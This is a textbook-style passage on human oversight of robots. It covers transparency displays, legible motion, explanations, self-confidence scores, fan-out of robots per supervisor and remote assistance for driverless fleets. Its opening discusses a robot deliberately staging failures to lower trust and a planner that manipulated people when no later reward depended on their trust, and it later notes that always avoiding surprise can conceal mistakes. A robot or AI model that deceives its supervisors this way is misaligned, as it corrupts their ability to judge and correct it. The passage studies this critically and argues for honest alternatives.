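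Staged failures have practical weaknesses. Earlier research reviewed in *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) found that the first failure reduces trust more than later ones do, so dropping three bottles may achieve little more than dropping one. The effect may also wear off. In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (2026), Violette, Wu and colleagues had people bet money on a robot after watching videos of it, and found that successes restored its perceived reliability after a failure. A robot that works with someone every day might therefore have to keep failing on purpose.

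### Honest ways to lower trust

The simulated arm had no honest alternative, because it couldn't speak or choose to leave the glass to the person. If it could leave the glass, which scores 0, and never dropped the can, it would average at least 0, better than the deceptive policy's −1.36. Mangalindan and colleagues' robot can ask for help, which leaves the hard object to the person without giving them any false evidence.

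If a person needs to see a robot fail before they believe it can, the robot can show them a real failure. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) proposes structured first sessions in which people experience a robot's limits before they use it unsupervised. At the table, the arm could announce that it often drops thin stems and then try to lift a plastic wine glass. The person would learn from experience, as they would from a staged failure, but the lesson would be true and limited to glasses. Nobody has directly compared real and staged failures, so the size of the effect is unknown.

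Removing deliberate failures and denials from the robot's list of actions is a more dependable way to rule out deception than discouraging them through the reward. Guo and colleagues added a bonus for gaining trust, and the bonus shrank with each site. It stopped most of the wrong advice, but the planner still manipulated people at the last site, because no later rewards depended on their trust.

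Removing those actions doesn't guarantee honesty, since a robot can also mislead people with real successes. Clearing three bottles before the glass is a fair way to build trust if the arm can hold a glass. But if it drops nine glasses in ten, the same three successes would encourage the person not to step in when the robot reaches for the glass.

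## Does showing the robot's goals and confidence help its supervisor?

Transparency is the extent to which a person can see an agent's goals, reasons, expected results and confidence. For example, if a robot arm drops nine out of ten wine glasses, the person can learn this from its success rate before it moves, so the arm doesn't need to fail on purpose to show it. A robot can provide transparency on a screen, through the shape of its movements, by choosing plans that people expect, or in words. In experiments, transparency has usually helped people accept a machine's good decisions, but it has less reliably helped them catch bad ones.

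### Displays with three levels

The Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model is the usual guide to what a display should show. Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues (2018) describe a level of display to support each of these in *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*.

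| Level | What the display shows | At the table |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Goals, plans and current actions | Next: clear the wine glass |
| 2 | Reasons and constraints | The glass looks dry, and the gripper is empty |
| 3 | Predicted results and uncertainty | 89% likely to lift it safely; it may still be wet |

A BDI agent already stores most of what levels 1 and 2 require, because its intention supplies the goal and its context conditions supply the reasons. Level 3 requires a model that predicts results, such as the POMDP that the arm used to decide whether the glass was dry.

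*Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) tested the levels on people who supervised a mixed group of uncrewed vehicles. For each mission, a software agent recommended one plan and offered another as a backup. Every participant completed eight missions on each of three displays. In three of the eight, the recommended plan was wrong because of outside information, such as the commander's intent, so participants had to combine what the agent showed them with what they already knew. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for Australia's defence science agency, gives the rates.

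| Display | Accepted the plan when it was right | Rejected the plan when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Basic plan | 76% | 55% |
| Plan and reasons | 87% | 67% |
| Plan, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% |

Accepting every recommendation would have been right in 62.5% of missions. These rates work out to correct decisions in about 68% of missions with the basic display, which is little better, and 86% with the fullest one.

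Showing the agent's reasons helped participants with both right and wrong plans, but showing its uncertainty helped almost only when the plan was wrong. The notes about uncertainty were specific, such as "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed", and probably helped people see where their own information mattered. Participants didn't report a heavier workload or take longer to decide, and they trusted the agent's suggestions more with the fullest display than with the basic one.

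These are some of the best results for any transparency display, but the conditions were favourable. Bhaskara notes that the supporting information on screen was always accurate, even when the recommendation was wrong. Barnes, Lakhmani and colleagues (2019), in *Issues in Human‒Agent Communication*, add that experiments on the SAT model used static decisions, each independent of the one before. By contrast, a person watching an arm clear a table has to follow a changing scene.

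### Mixed results from other displays

Other experiments also found that showing reasons tends to help, but their results differ on what else to show. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues describe a follow-up to Mercado and colleagues' experiment that showed predictions and uncertainty separately. People again performed best when they saw everything, but this time they took longer to respond. In another experiment, participants monitored a simulated robot that carried supplies for an infantry squad. Adding predictions to the display improved their answers about the robot's reasons and about what would happen next. Adding uncertainty did not improve their answers further, perhaps because they had no recommendation to reject.

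More information has also made performance worse. Bhaskara describes a route-planning experiment in which people who saw reasons and predictions used more fuel than people who saw reasons alone.

van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, reviewed 17 experiments. They found a promising overall effect on situation awareness and performance, without added workload, when people responded to an agent's proposals or supervised it. The results varied with the task and with how well designers had built the information into the main display. Rajabiyazdi was more cautious after combining ten studies in a meta-analysis, which could not establish that transparency improves task performance on average. The two findings are compatible if transparency helps in some tasks and not in others, so a designer can't assume that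 a display will work without testing it on the task in question.

Only one of the 17 experiments was in robotics, and more than half were military. Professionals have benefited in at least one other field, nuclear power. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* reports two simulator experiments in which licensed nuclear crews did better when they could see the workings of automation that controlled single components of the plant.

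### Better judgement or more agreement?

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) distinguishes good judgement about automated advice from mere agreement with it. In the experiment, 131 students each chose vehicles for 200 missions, with advice that was right 75% of the time. For half of the missions, a fuller display showed how the software had scored each vehicle and which conditions it had used. With that display, participants accepted good advice more often, decided faster, reported less workload and trusted the advice more.

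Participants who saw the fuller display were no better at rejecting bad advice, although the display contained the evidence they needed. When the software had overlooked fog or rain, for instance, the symbol for it was missing from the chart, which participants could have noticed by comparing the chart with the map. The fuller display mainly made them more inclined to agree with the advice.

Under the table-clearing scores, making people more willing to agree with the robot may not help the team. Suppose the arm reaches for 100 wine glasses and would lift 75 of them safely. A new display makes people 10 percentage points more likely to let it continue, whether or not it is about to drop the glass. The arm clears 7.5 more glasses, gaining 22.5 points, but breaks 2.5 more, losing 22.5 points. The person trusts the arm more and intervenes less, but the team's score is unchanged. The students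 did better than this because they accepted more good advice without accepting significantly more bad advice. But the same pattern would not help a supervisor whose main concern was broken glasses.

Some studies found even less benefit. *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues, 2021) found that with greater transparency, people checked the automation less and their decisions were no more accurate. Telling people to be careful may not solve the problem. *Calibrating reliance on automated advice* tested feedback that told participants when their trust was inappropriate and asked them to check the display carefully. Transparency improved their accuracy, but the feedback did not.

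A supervisor beside a moving arm also has little time to read. *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure* cut the time for each decision from 25 seconds to 12. People became less accurate. The more transparent display still helped, but it didn't make up for having less time.

### Movements that reveal the goal

A person standing next to a robot may be watching its arm and not a screen. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, proposed using the movement itself to reveal the goal. They assume that people read a robot's movements much as a robot reads theirs in inverse planning. If the arm has reached point q, the observer's belief is

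P(g | path so far) ∝ P(g) × exp(−C − V_g(q)) / exp(−V_g(start)),

where C is the cost of the path so far and V_g is the cost of the cheapest route to goal g from the point in brackets. A goal becomes more probable if the path so far would have been an efficient way to approach it.

Legible motion makes the true goal, g*, probable as early as possible. Its score is a weighted average over a movement that lasts T seconds:

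legibility = ∫ P(g* | path up to time t) × (T − t) dt / ∫ (T − t) dt.

The weight T − t makes early moments count most. Predictable motion minimises the cost of the whole path, because someone who already knows the goal expects the arm to take an efficient route.

Suppose the glass and the can of fish stand in a row 40 cm in front of the arm, the glass 10 cm left of centre and the can 10 cm right. Every 5 cm of travel adds one unit to the path's cost, and the observer initially considers both goals equally likely. The arm can go straight to the glass or swing left on the way. The table gives the observer's belief when the arm is 20 cm from the row.

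| Path to the glass | Length | P(glass), if the goal is the glass or the can | P(glass), if it could also be a phone 30 cm left of centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 41 cm | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Swinging 15 cm to the left | 46 cm | 0.91 | 0.29 |

With two possible goals, 5 cm of extra travel makes the goal much clearer, so a supervisor who wants to save the glass can act sooner. If there is also a phone on the table, the same movement is misleading, because the first half of the curved path points straight at the phone and the observer gives a probability of 0.69 that the phone is the goal. A robot that plans legible motion therefore needs to know which goals the person thinks are possible.

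Dragan and Srinivasa found in *Generating Legible Motion* (2013) that moderately exaggerating a robot's movements made its goal clearer to novices, but that exaggeration beyond a certain point made them less confident about the goal. In *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (2015), Dragan, Bauman and colleagues found that people collaborated more fluently with a robot when its motion was legible than when it was predictable. Motion planned only to reach the goal and avoid collisions could harm coordination.

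Legible motion shows only where the arm is going. If the robot has misclassified a wet glass as dry, its arm will move towards the glass just as clearly. If a screen already shows the goal, the detour used to make the motion legible adds travel and may look like a fault.

### Expected plans and explained plans

The same choice between meeting expectations and conveying information arises for whole plans. In explicable planning, a robot gives up some efficiency to do what the person expects. It needs a model of how the person sees the task, which may lack facts that the robot has.

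Suppose the arm can carry a glass to the tray directly or by a longer route. The direct route takes 4 seconds but strains a worn joint. The designer counts that strain as 8 extra seconds. The person knows nothing about the joint.

| Route | Cost in the robot's model | Cost in the person's model |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 12 | 4 |
| Longer | 7 | 7 |

An explicable planner can choose the plan π that minimises

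C_R(π) + w × [C_H(π) − C_H*],

where C_R is the cost in the robot's model, C_H is the cost in the person's model, C_H* is the lowest cost of any plan in the person's model, and w sets how much surprise matters. The direct route scores 12 and the longer one 7 + 3w. If w is above about 1.67, the robot takes the direct route.

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, proposed that the robot keep its preferred plan and change the person's model instead. The robot searches for the smallest set of facts that would make its plan the best one in the person's model. The person might also be wrong about the arm's weight and the age of its camera, but neither affects the route, so the robot explains only that the direct route strains a worn joint. If the explanation takes 2 seconds, the longer route has a total cost of 9 with the explanation included,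 compared with 12 for the direct route, and the person will already know about the joint next time.

The explanation also helps with supervision. If the robot took the direct route, it would surprise no one, but nobody would learn about the joint. Once the robot mentions the joint, the person can arrange a repair. They may also know that somebody replaced it yesterday and that the robot's record is out of date. Surprise is sometimes the only sign a supervisor gets that their model differs from the robot's, so a robot that always avoids surprising people can conceal its own mistakes.

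A robot can build trust by doing what people expect, as it did in Zahedi and colleagues' experiment. But their robot followed the expected plan without explaining why it would have preferred another, so the experiment doesn't show whether a short explanation would have built as much trust.

### When to explain, and what to say

People soon tire of a robot that explains every action. *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (Wang, Calandra and Klös, 2025) asked 33 people from universities when they would want an explanation from a kitchen robot and what it should contain. Each participant read three to six short scenarios. In one, the user asks the robot to load some cups into the dishwasher, but it goes to the dishwasher first, leaving the cups on the table. It does this because it can't open the door with its hands full.

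The more surprised participants were, the more likely they were to want an explanation. Each extra point on a five-point scale of surprise multiplied the odds by 3.3, so someone with an even chance of wanting an explanation would have a 77% chance if they were one point more surprised. Participants also rated the usefulness of six kinds of explanation from 1 to 5.

| Content of the explanation | Average usefulness |
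|---|---|
| The facts that led to the action | 4.4 |
| Those facts and an unnecessary further action | 4.1 |
| A long list of current beliefs | 3.9 |
| A long list of current intentions | 3.3 |
| The overall goal | 1.6 |
| The action itself | 1.5 |

The ratings support the main idea of model reconciliation, that a robot should supply the missing fact and little else. The low score for the overall goal is more surprising, because Luckcuck and colleagues cite small studies in which people often preferred explanations that referred to the goal. The results may differ because the user in the dishwasher scenario had given the order and already knew the goal. Someone who walked in halfway through might find it more useful to be told.

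Wang and colleagues turned these preferences into two algorithms for robots programmed in Jason. For each action, the robot keeps a list of the actions a person would expect next. If its next action isn't on the list, it explains itself and adds that action to the list. To build the explanation, it looks up the context conditions of its current plan and of the larger plans the current one serves. At the table, the first time the arm skipped a wet glass, it could say that it did so because the glass was wet.

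The rule is simple enough to run on almost any BDI robot, but it has two weaknesses for supervision. Skipping a glass would no longer count as unexpected, so if the arm later skipped one because it was chipped, it might not explain why. The rule also produces no explanation when the robot does the expected thing for a bad reason, such as reaching for a wet glass that it believes is dry. The study measured what people said they would like after reading about a robot, but did not test whether the explanations helped anyone decide when to intervene.

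### Reports of the robot's own confidence

A supervisor may know that a robot has a good reason for an action without knowing how likely the action is to succeed. Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues developed factorized machine self-confidence, a way for an autonomous system to report confidence in its own ability to do a task. Its five parts cover whether the system has understood the task, whether its model fits the world, how good its planning method is, what results the system expects, and how well it has done before. Keeping them separate is useful because a supervisor would respond differently to each. For example, the supervisor should give a clearer order if the system has misunderstood the task, but may need to do the job themselves if the system expects a poor result.

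A simple score for the expected result compares good outcomes with bad ones:

x = (U − L) / (U + L),

where U is the average amount by which results exceed a chosen standard, counting worse results as zero, and L is the average amount by which they fall short, counting better results as zero. The score runs from −1 to 1. With a standard of 0 points, a dry glass that the arm lifts 95% of the time has U = 0.95 × 3 = 2.85 and L = 0.05 × 9 = 0.45, so x is 0.73. For a wet glass, with a 40% chance of success, x is −0.64.

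This score reflects the stakes as well as the chance of success. The same 75% chance gives a score of 1 for a bottle, 0.2 for the can and 0 for the glass. A negative score means the person should step in, so they don't have to remember a different break-even point for each object. But the score is only as accurate as the points and probabilities used to calculate it, so a robot with the wrong penalty for a broken glass would report misplaced confidence.

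In *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022) tested whether it helps people to see a robot's assessment of its own ability. Online participants guided a simulated robot through a grid and could switch between driving it and letting it drive itself. Seeing the robot's self-assessment before the task brought their reliance closer to what the robot could do and improved performance, while the trust they reported rose only slightly. This is better for a supervisor than a large rise in trust would be.

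About half of the 131 students in the 2024 experiment also saw whether the software was "highly confident" (90%) or "somewhat confident" (60%). Over all missions, these labels had no effect on accuracy, speed, workload or trust. Students who saw the labels did take longer and reject more advice when confidence was lower, but they rejected more good advice as well as more bad, and were no better at telling the two apart.

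This may be because participants chose between two plans, and even advice at 60% was more likely to be right than wrong. Someone with no other evidence should have accepted the advice at either confidence level, so the label could help only by prompting them to look more closely. The article contrasts this with a 2006 experiment by McGuirl and Sarter on ice forming on aircraft, in which low-confidence advice was right only 25% of the time. Pilots in that experiment could do better by rejecting such advice, and the confidence display made them less likely to follow bad advice.

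With the table-clearing scores, confidence labels of 60% and 90% could be very useful for the wine glass, because they fall on either side of its 75% break-even point. They would be useless for a bottle, since the person loses nothing by letting the arm try. Before building the display, a designer can check whether any likely reading would change what the supervisor should do. If none would, the display would only give the supervisor more to read.

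### Harm from more information

The clearest recent case of harm is in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2025), in which 24 US Army aviators did several tasks at once in a computer simulation. Software estimated their workload and, based on that estimate, either offered to take over a task or took it over without asking. In half of the sessions, the display showed the automation's state and its reasons. This increased the pilots' workload, which the researchers had expected it to reduce, and made them less efficient at juggling the tasks and monitoring the system. The pilots also understood the situation less well and were worse at predicting what would come next.

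Transparency alone did not significantly raise trust either, which depended more on whether pilots could choose to hand over a task. Vogl and colleagues recommend hiding the automation's reasons by default during demanding flight and showing them selectively or on request.

This result is compatible with Mercado and colleagues' findings because the two displays served different purposes. Mercado and colleagues' participants had to judge a plan, and the display contained the evidence for that judgement. The pilots had flying tasks to do, and information about the automation competed for their attention. A person cooking while a robot arm clears the table is probably more like the pilots.

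Adding a small detail to an agent's explanation can remove the explanation's benefit. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues describe experiments with RoboLeader, a software agent that recommends route changes for a convoy. When people had little information of their own, a short reason such as dense fog ahead made them less likely to follow bad recommendations. When the agent also gave the age of the report, such as one hour, the benefit disappeared. The age was relevant, since fog can clear in an hour, but participants may not have known how to interpret it. People who saw the short reason alone performed better than the others but reported less trust, so a designer who picked the display with the highest trust ratings would have picked a worse one.

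Explanations can also persuade people of something false. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found that explanations from an AI system made people more likely to accept its recommendations whether or not they were correct. Most experiments on displays use conditions too favorable to reveal the full danger. In the experiment with 131 students, for example, the chart accurately recorded a faulty calculation, so a careful reader could find the fault. A learned model's written reasoning may not reflect how it chose its action, in which case even careful reading may not help. A supervisor who reads "the glass is dry" also has less reason to check the glass.

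Some of these harms depend on timing. In *Designing Intent Communication for Agent-Human Collaboration*, Li, Chiossi and colleagues (2025) propose that a robot give reasons and predictions while it is planning or unsure, and only brief cues while it acts. Similarly, Barnes and colleagues suggest that a late message from a driverless car could lead the driver to intervene wrongly if it implies that immediate action is needed. Both ideas are untested, but they fit the results on time pressure and workload. At the table, the arm could show its reasons and its chance of success before reaching for the glass, and only its goal while moving.

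Luckcuck and colleagues suggest a partial remedy for false explanations. When their rover reports an obstacle, it could also show the operator a picture of what it detected. Similarly, the arm could show its camera image of the glass next to the word "dry". The person could then check whether the glass was dry, provided the image was clear enough to show a film of water.

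## How much should a robot do alone, and how many can one person watch?

A supervisor can compare the word "dry" with a camera image of one glass, but not with images from ten tables at once. How many robots one person can supervise depends on how much each robot does alone, how often it needs help and how long that help takes.

### Changing who does what

In adjustable autonomy, the person, the robot or both can change the level of automation while the robot works. *Learning effects in variable autonomy human-robot systems* (2023) describes a mobile robot with two levels. In teleoperation, the operator drives the robot with a joystick. In autonomy, the operator clicks a destination on a map, and the robot plans a route and drives there.

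| Who can change the level | Usual signal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Only the person | The robot seems to be struggling | The person has to be watching |
| Only the robot | Low confidence or an unfamiliar scene | The robot may not detect its own mistake |
| Either | Any of these, or slow progress | They may compete for control |

When either the person or the robot can change the robot's level of autonomy, researchers call it mixed initiative. The definition in *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots* (2019) requires both to have the authority to seize control, so a robot that can only ask for help doesn't qualify.

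A robot with that authority needs a signal for when to use it. *Trust, Shared Understanding and Locus of Control in Mixed-Initiative Robotic Systems* (2021) uses the gap between the robot's actual performance and a route planner's calculation of how well it should be doing if nothing interferes. If the expected speed is 0.5 metres per second and the actual speed is 0.1, the software may change the level. The researchers tuned the software on records of what operators had done to improve performance in earlier experiments.

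The gap shows that something is wrong, but not what. An operator may have slowed down because of a distraction or to look more closely at a cracked wall. *A Hierarchical Variable Autonomy Mixed-Initiative Framework for Human-Robot Teaming in Mobile Robotics* (Panagopoulos, 2022) added information about the operator's state and intent. In a simulated disaster, the new method led to fewer conflicts over control and fewer collisions than an earlier one.

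Passing control to a person takes several steps. At the table, a handover could run like this:

1. The arm detects a problem, such as a glass slipping in its gripper.
2. It stops in a position it can hold, with the gripper closed.
3. It tells the person what happened and what it proposes to do.
4. The person looks at the table and confirms that they have taken control.
5. The person moves the arm, and the robot suspends its own plan.
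6. The person gives control back, and the robot checks where everything is before it continues.

The robot has to make itself safe before it asks for help, because the person may take ten seconds to understand the problem. A robot arm can usually wait that long, but a car at motorway speed travels about 300 metres in that time. The check at the end matters because the person may have moved things, which would leave the robot's belief state out of date.

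### Fan-out

Olsen and Goodrich (2003), in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, called the number of robots that one person can operate at once the fan-out. A common estimate is

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1.

Neglect time is how long a robot can work unattended before its performance becomes unacceptable. Interaction time is how long the person then needs to get it going again. If a robot can work for 90 seconds unattended and each interaction takes 30 seconds, the fan-out, or the number of robots one person can manage, is 90 / 30 + 1 = 4. While the person helps one robot, the other three work, and the next one needs attention just as the person becomes free.

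This timetable leaves no slack. If two robots stop at the same moment, one of them sits idle for 30 seconds. If the times were regular, that delay would soon space the robots out and the waiting would end. But real times vary, so robots keep stopping together. The table shows what a standard queueing model predicts if both times vary randomly (with exponential distributions) around the same averages.

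| Robots | Average wait for help | Average number of robots working |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 seconds | 0.75 |
| 2 | 8 seconds | 1.4 |
| 3 | 18 seconds | 2.0 |
| 4 | 31 seconds | 2.4 |

With four robots, the simple estimate implies that three are always working, but the model gives an average of 2.4. At least two robots need the person at once about half the time, even though the person is idle about a fifth of the time. A 31-second wait is a nuisance if the robot is sorting parcels but could be dangerous if it is blocking a fire exit.

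The estimate also ignores the time a person needs to work out what a robot has been doing. If that takes 15 seconds, the interaction time rises to 45 seconds and the fan-out falls to 3. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) added several kinds of waiting to a simulation of people supervising drones. The predicted number of drones per person fell by up to 67%, and the largest delays came from operators who had lost track of the situation and didn't notice that a drone needed attention.

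Fan-out works best for robots that ask for help. A supervisor who has to catch mistakes the robots don't report must keep checking all of them. Suppose a person watches four table-clearing arms in turn for five seconds each, and an arm takes four seconds to reach a glass. About 55% of reaches would start and finish while the person was looking at other arms. A veto that works well with one arm would then be of little use. Having each arm wait for approval before it reaches for the riskiest objects would be safer, but would shorten its neglect time.

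### The cost of good automation

If robots rarely need help, the estimate allows one person to supervise a great many. But that person then gets less practice at helping and has less reason to pay attention. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) pointed out that designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, then leave people to do whatever the designers couldn't automate. Operators lose skill through lack of use, yet they have to take over when something unusual happens, which is when the job is hardest. She also cited research showing that even highly motivated people can't keep watching effectively for more than about half an hour when little happens. She concluded that the most successful automation may need the greatest investment in operator training.

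People who only monitor a task also understand it less well than people who do it. Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, had people make navigation decisions with an expert system, which then failed. Those who had relied on full automation had poorer situation awareness and took longer to decide after the failure. Situation awareness fell less at intermediate levels of automation, where people still took part in the decisions.

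*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined 18 experiments to see how general this pattern was. More automation improved routine performance and tended to reduce workload, but it also reduced people's situation awareness and made them worse at coping when the automation failed. These harms were most likely when automation went beyond analysing information to selecting actions. By that measure, an arm that picks which glass to clear is riskier than a system that only marks the wet glasses on a screen.

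Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder. Jamieson and Skraaning looked for it among licensed operators in a realistic nuclear plant simulator and didn't find it. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), they questioned whether results from simple laboratory tasks apply to skilled professionals. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied the same year that the study didn't properly test the effect.

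The dispute leaves the trade-off uncertain for trained crews, who work together and practise for emergencies. Home users are much more like the laboratory participants, so designers of home robots should expect the trade-off until tests show otherwise. It may still be worth accepting. If more automation gains the team 0.1 points on each of 200 objects but loses it 9 points because the person handles one failure worse, the team gains 11 points overall. The result would be very different if the failure could injure someone.

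### Remote assistance for driverless cars

Driverless cars are the clearest everyday test of these ideas, because a small remote staff supports a large fleet. In early 2026, seven US companies answered questions from Senator Edward Markey about this work, and most said that their remote staff can advise a vehicle but not drive it. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) states that the company's trucks act on advice only if they can do so safely, and that if nobody answers, they are designed to make a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway.

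Motional's reply describes a sequence much like the handover at the table. The car stops safely, asks for help, and sends a description of the situation with a proposed plan. The remote agent approves the plan or suggests another path, such as two lane changes around a blocked pick-up area. The car checks its surroundings again and moves only if it detects no danger. If remote help doesn't solve the problem, the car stays where it is and the company may send someone. The agent never takes control, so the car must still avoid collisions while it waits.

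Waymo explains in its letter that its agents don't watch particular cars. A car sends a request when it meets an ambiguous situation, sometimes when it could confidently proceed, and any free agent with the right training can answer. Requests range from checking whether a car is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle. The car resolves most requests itself before an agent replies, and it can reject the reply.

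Waymo had about 70 agents on duty at any time for more than 3,000 cars, or roughly one for every 43 cars. Not all the cars are on the road at once, though, and Waymo treats the actual ratio as confidential. At 30 seconds per interaction, a fan-out of 43 would require each car to drive alone for 21 minutes between interactions. Waymo's interactions typically last only seconds, so its cars could ask for help more often. Waymo also reported 400,000 trips a week, which is about 34 an hour for each agent on duty. If every trip produced one request, each agent would receive one roughly every 106 seconds.

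Nobody outside the companies can check whether that is close to the real workload. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, found that all seven companies refused to disclose how often remote staff intervene, and that there are no federal standards for remote assistance. Motional did disclose that unusual stationary obstacles made up about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% by 2026. That suggests its cars got better at handling those obstacles, but without the total number of requests, we can't tell how much less help they need.

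### When many cars ask at once

On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across almost a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a human agent to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), but the surge in requests created a backlog, and some cars waited in the road for an answer.

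The Voice of San Francisco reported that Waymo's data showed 1,593 stoppages of at least two minutes each. One car could account for several of them. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) records that people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. Waymo cars also delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires. City dispatchers called the company's emergency line 31 times and once spent 53 minutes on hold, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

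Fan-out calculations usually assume that robots need help independently, but the power cut gave hundreds of cars the same problem at once. If one agent covers 43 cars, all of them need help at the same time and each answer takes 30 seconds, the last car waits 21 minutes for its turn. The cars also got in each other's way. Stanford CIS pointed out that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the system handles each car's request separately.

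Waymo responded by giving its cars information about power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively, and by prioritizing among urgent problems. Fewer requests should shorten the queues, but more cars will cross without a person's confirmation. Zoox wrote in its letter to Markey that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and, if necessary, brings in more of them or reduces the number of robotaxis available. That limits the fleet to what the staff can support, although a sudden power cut could still catch cars already on the road.

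### Wrong answers and remote driving

The companies told Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. His office doubts this because the Waymo car in Austin drove past a school bus after a remote agent gave it a wrong answer. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) notes that the car had been the first vehicle to stop for the bus. The agent's answer led it to overturn its own correct decision.

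A car can reject a suggested path if its sensors detect a cyclist there. But this car asked about the bus because it was unsure, so it may have had little evidence against the agent's answer. To guard against wrong answers, a car could stay stopped unless its own sensors agreed with the answer, or it could ask a second agent. Either would cause more delay, which can also be dangerous, as the power cut showed.

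Tesla allows remote staff to drive its cars as a last resort, at up to 10 mph. Research cited by Markey's office suggests that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, and at 10 mph a car travels 1.3 metres in that time. By July 2026, three Tesla robotaxis had crashed under remote control, according to Electrek (2026). In one case, a remote operator took over a car that wouldn't move forward and drove it over a kerb into a metal fence at 8 mph. In another, the operator hit a construction barricade at 9 mph. According to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*, both cars had a safety monitor behind the wheel. The speed limit probably reduced the damage, but it didn't give the operators a better view or more time to understand the scene.

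Remote staff can also help after something goes wrong. The NTSB reports that when a Waymo car hit a student in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, a remote agent called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb.

A car that doesn't recognise a problem won't request help with it. *What California regulators want from Waymo* (Nusca, 2026) reports that on 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered an active construction closure. It doesn't say whether the cars requested help. If they didn't, more remote staff would have made no difference, because Waymo's agents respond to requests and don't watch the road.

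### Keeping trust high enough for the task

A supervisor with several robots also has to decide which ones to leave alone. Webb and Hunt propose active trust management, in which a team tries to keep trust good enough for each task (they call this "satisficing" trust) instead of repairing it only after a failure.

At the table, someone who thinks the arm has a 70% chance of success trusts it with the can but not the glass, which has a break-even point of 75%. The robot could show them evidence that it can hold a glass, if it has any, or leave the glass to them. Leaving the glass lowers the trust that the task requires, so they don't have to change their opinion of the robot.

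Before a mission, the team would survey people's trust, explain how the robots make decisions and agree on when their autonomy should change. An unreliable drone near civilians would get closer human control, for example, while a slow rover mapping an empty building could work alone. During the mission, the system would repeat four steps:

1. Measure signs of trust, such as how often people override a robot, how close they stay to it and how they move around it.
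2. Use these signs to update a probabilistic model of how far each team member trusts the others.
3. Compare the estimate with what the current task requires.
4. If they don't match, try to raise trust, warn people about a robot's limits, or give a person more control.

Afterwards, the team would use the records to simulate whether other actions would have worked better.

Researchers have tested only part of this. Webb, Hunt and colleagues tracked 22 people as each worked with two rovers in a space of about 200 square metres. In one condition, the experimenters deliberately interrupted communication with the rovers. Changes in trust, measured by questionnaires before and after, correlated with how closely people's movements matched those of the rover they used most. One participant said that trust did not return once it was broken.

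Synchronised movement might therefore give an early warning that trust is falling, without interrupting people with a questionnaire. But a correlation among 22 people doesn't show that the measure can track one person's trust from minute to minute, or that acting on it would help. People may also move in step with a robot because the task keeps them close together. Webb and Hunt report no test of a full system that measures synchrony and acts on the result.

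Overrides could mislead the system too. A person supervising four robots may stop overriding one because the other three need attention, and the model could wrongly count this as growing trust. It would then give the robot more freedom while nobody was watching it. Giving a person more control also takes more of their attention. If a radio failure lowered trust in every robot at once, the system would require closer supervision of all of them, and a single supervisor would face a backlog like the one Waymo's agents faced during the power cut.

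## How are trust, awareness and teamwork measured?

A team has to measure trust before it can manage it during a mission. Trust is an attitude, so researchers either ask people about it or infer it from their behavior, and the two methods often give different results. Awareness is easier to check because a person's understanding of the scene is either right or wrong. Researchers can measure some parts of teamwork by timing them, but a team that looks efficient may not feel efficient to the person in it.

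### Trust questionnaires

Most studies measure trust with a questionnaire, usually after the task, according to *A Review on Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (2021). The table compares four well-known questionnaires.

| Questionnaire | What people rate | When they usually answer | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muir's items | How predictable and dependable a machine is, their faith in it, and their overall trust | Repeatedly, between trials | Doubts about honesty |
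| Jian scale | 12 statements, such as "I am wary of the system", from 1 to 7 | Once, after the task | Mixed feelings, if the result is a single score |
| Trust Perception Scale-HRI | The percentage of the time that a robot will be reliable, predictable and so on | Before and after the task | How much a failure would matter |
| Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust | How well words such as "reliable" and "sincere" describe a robot | After the task | What the person would let the robot do |

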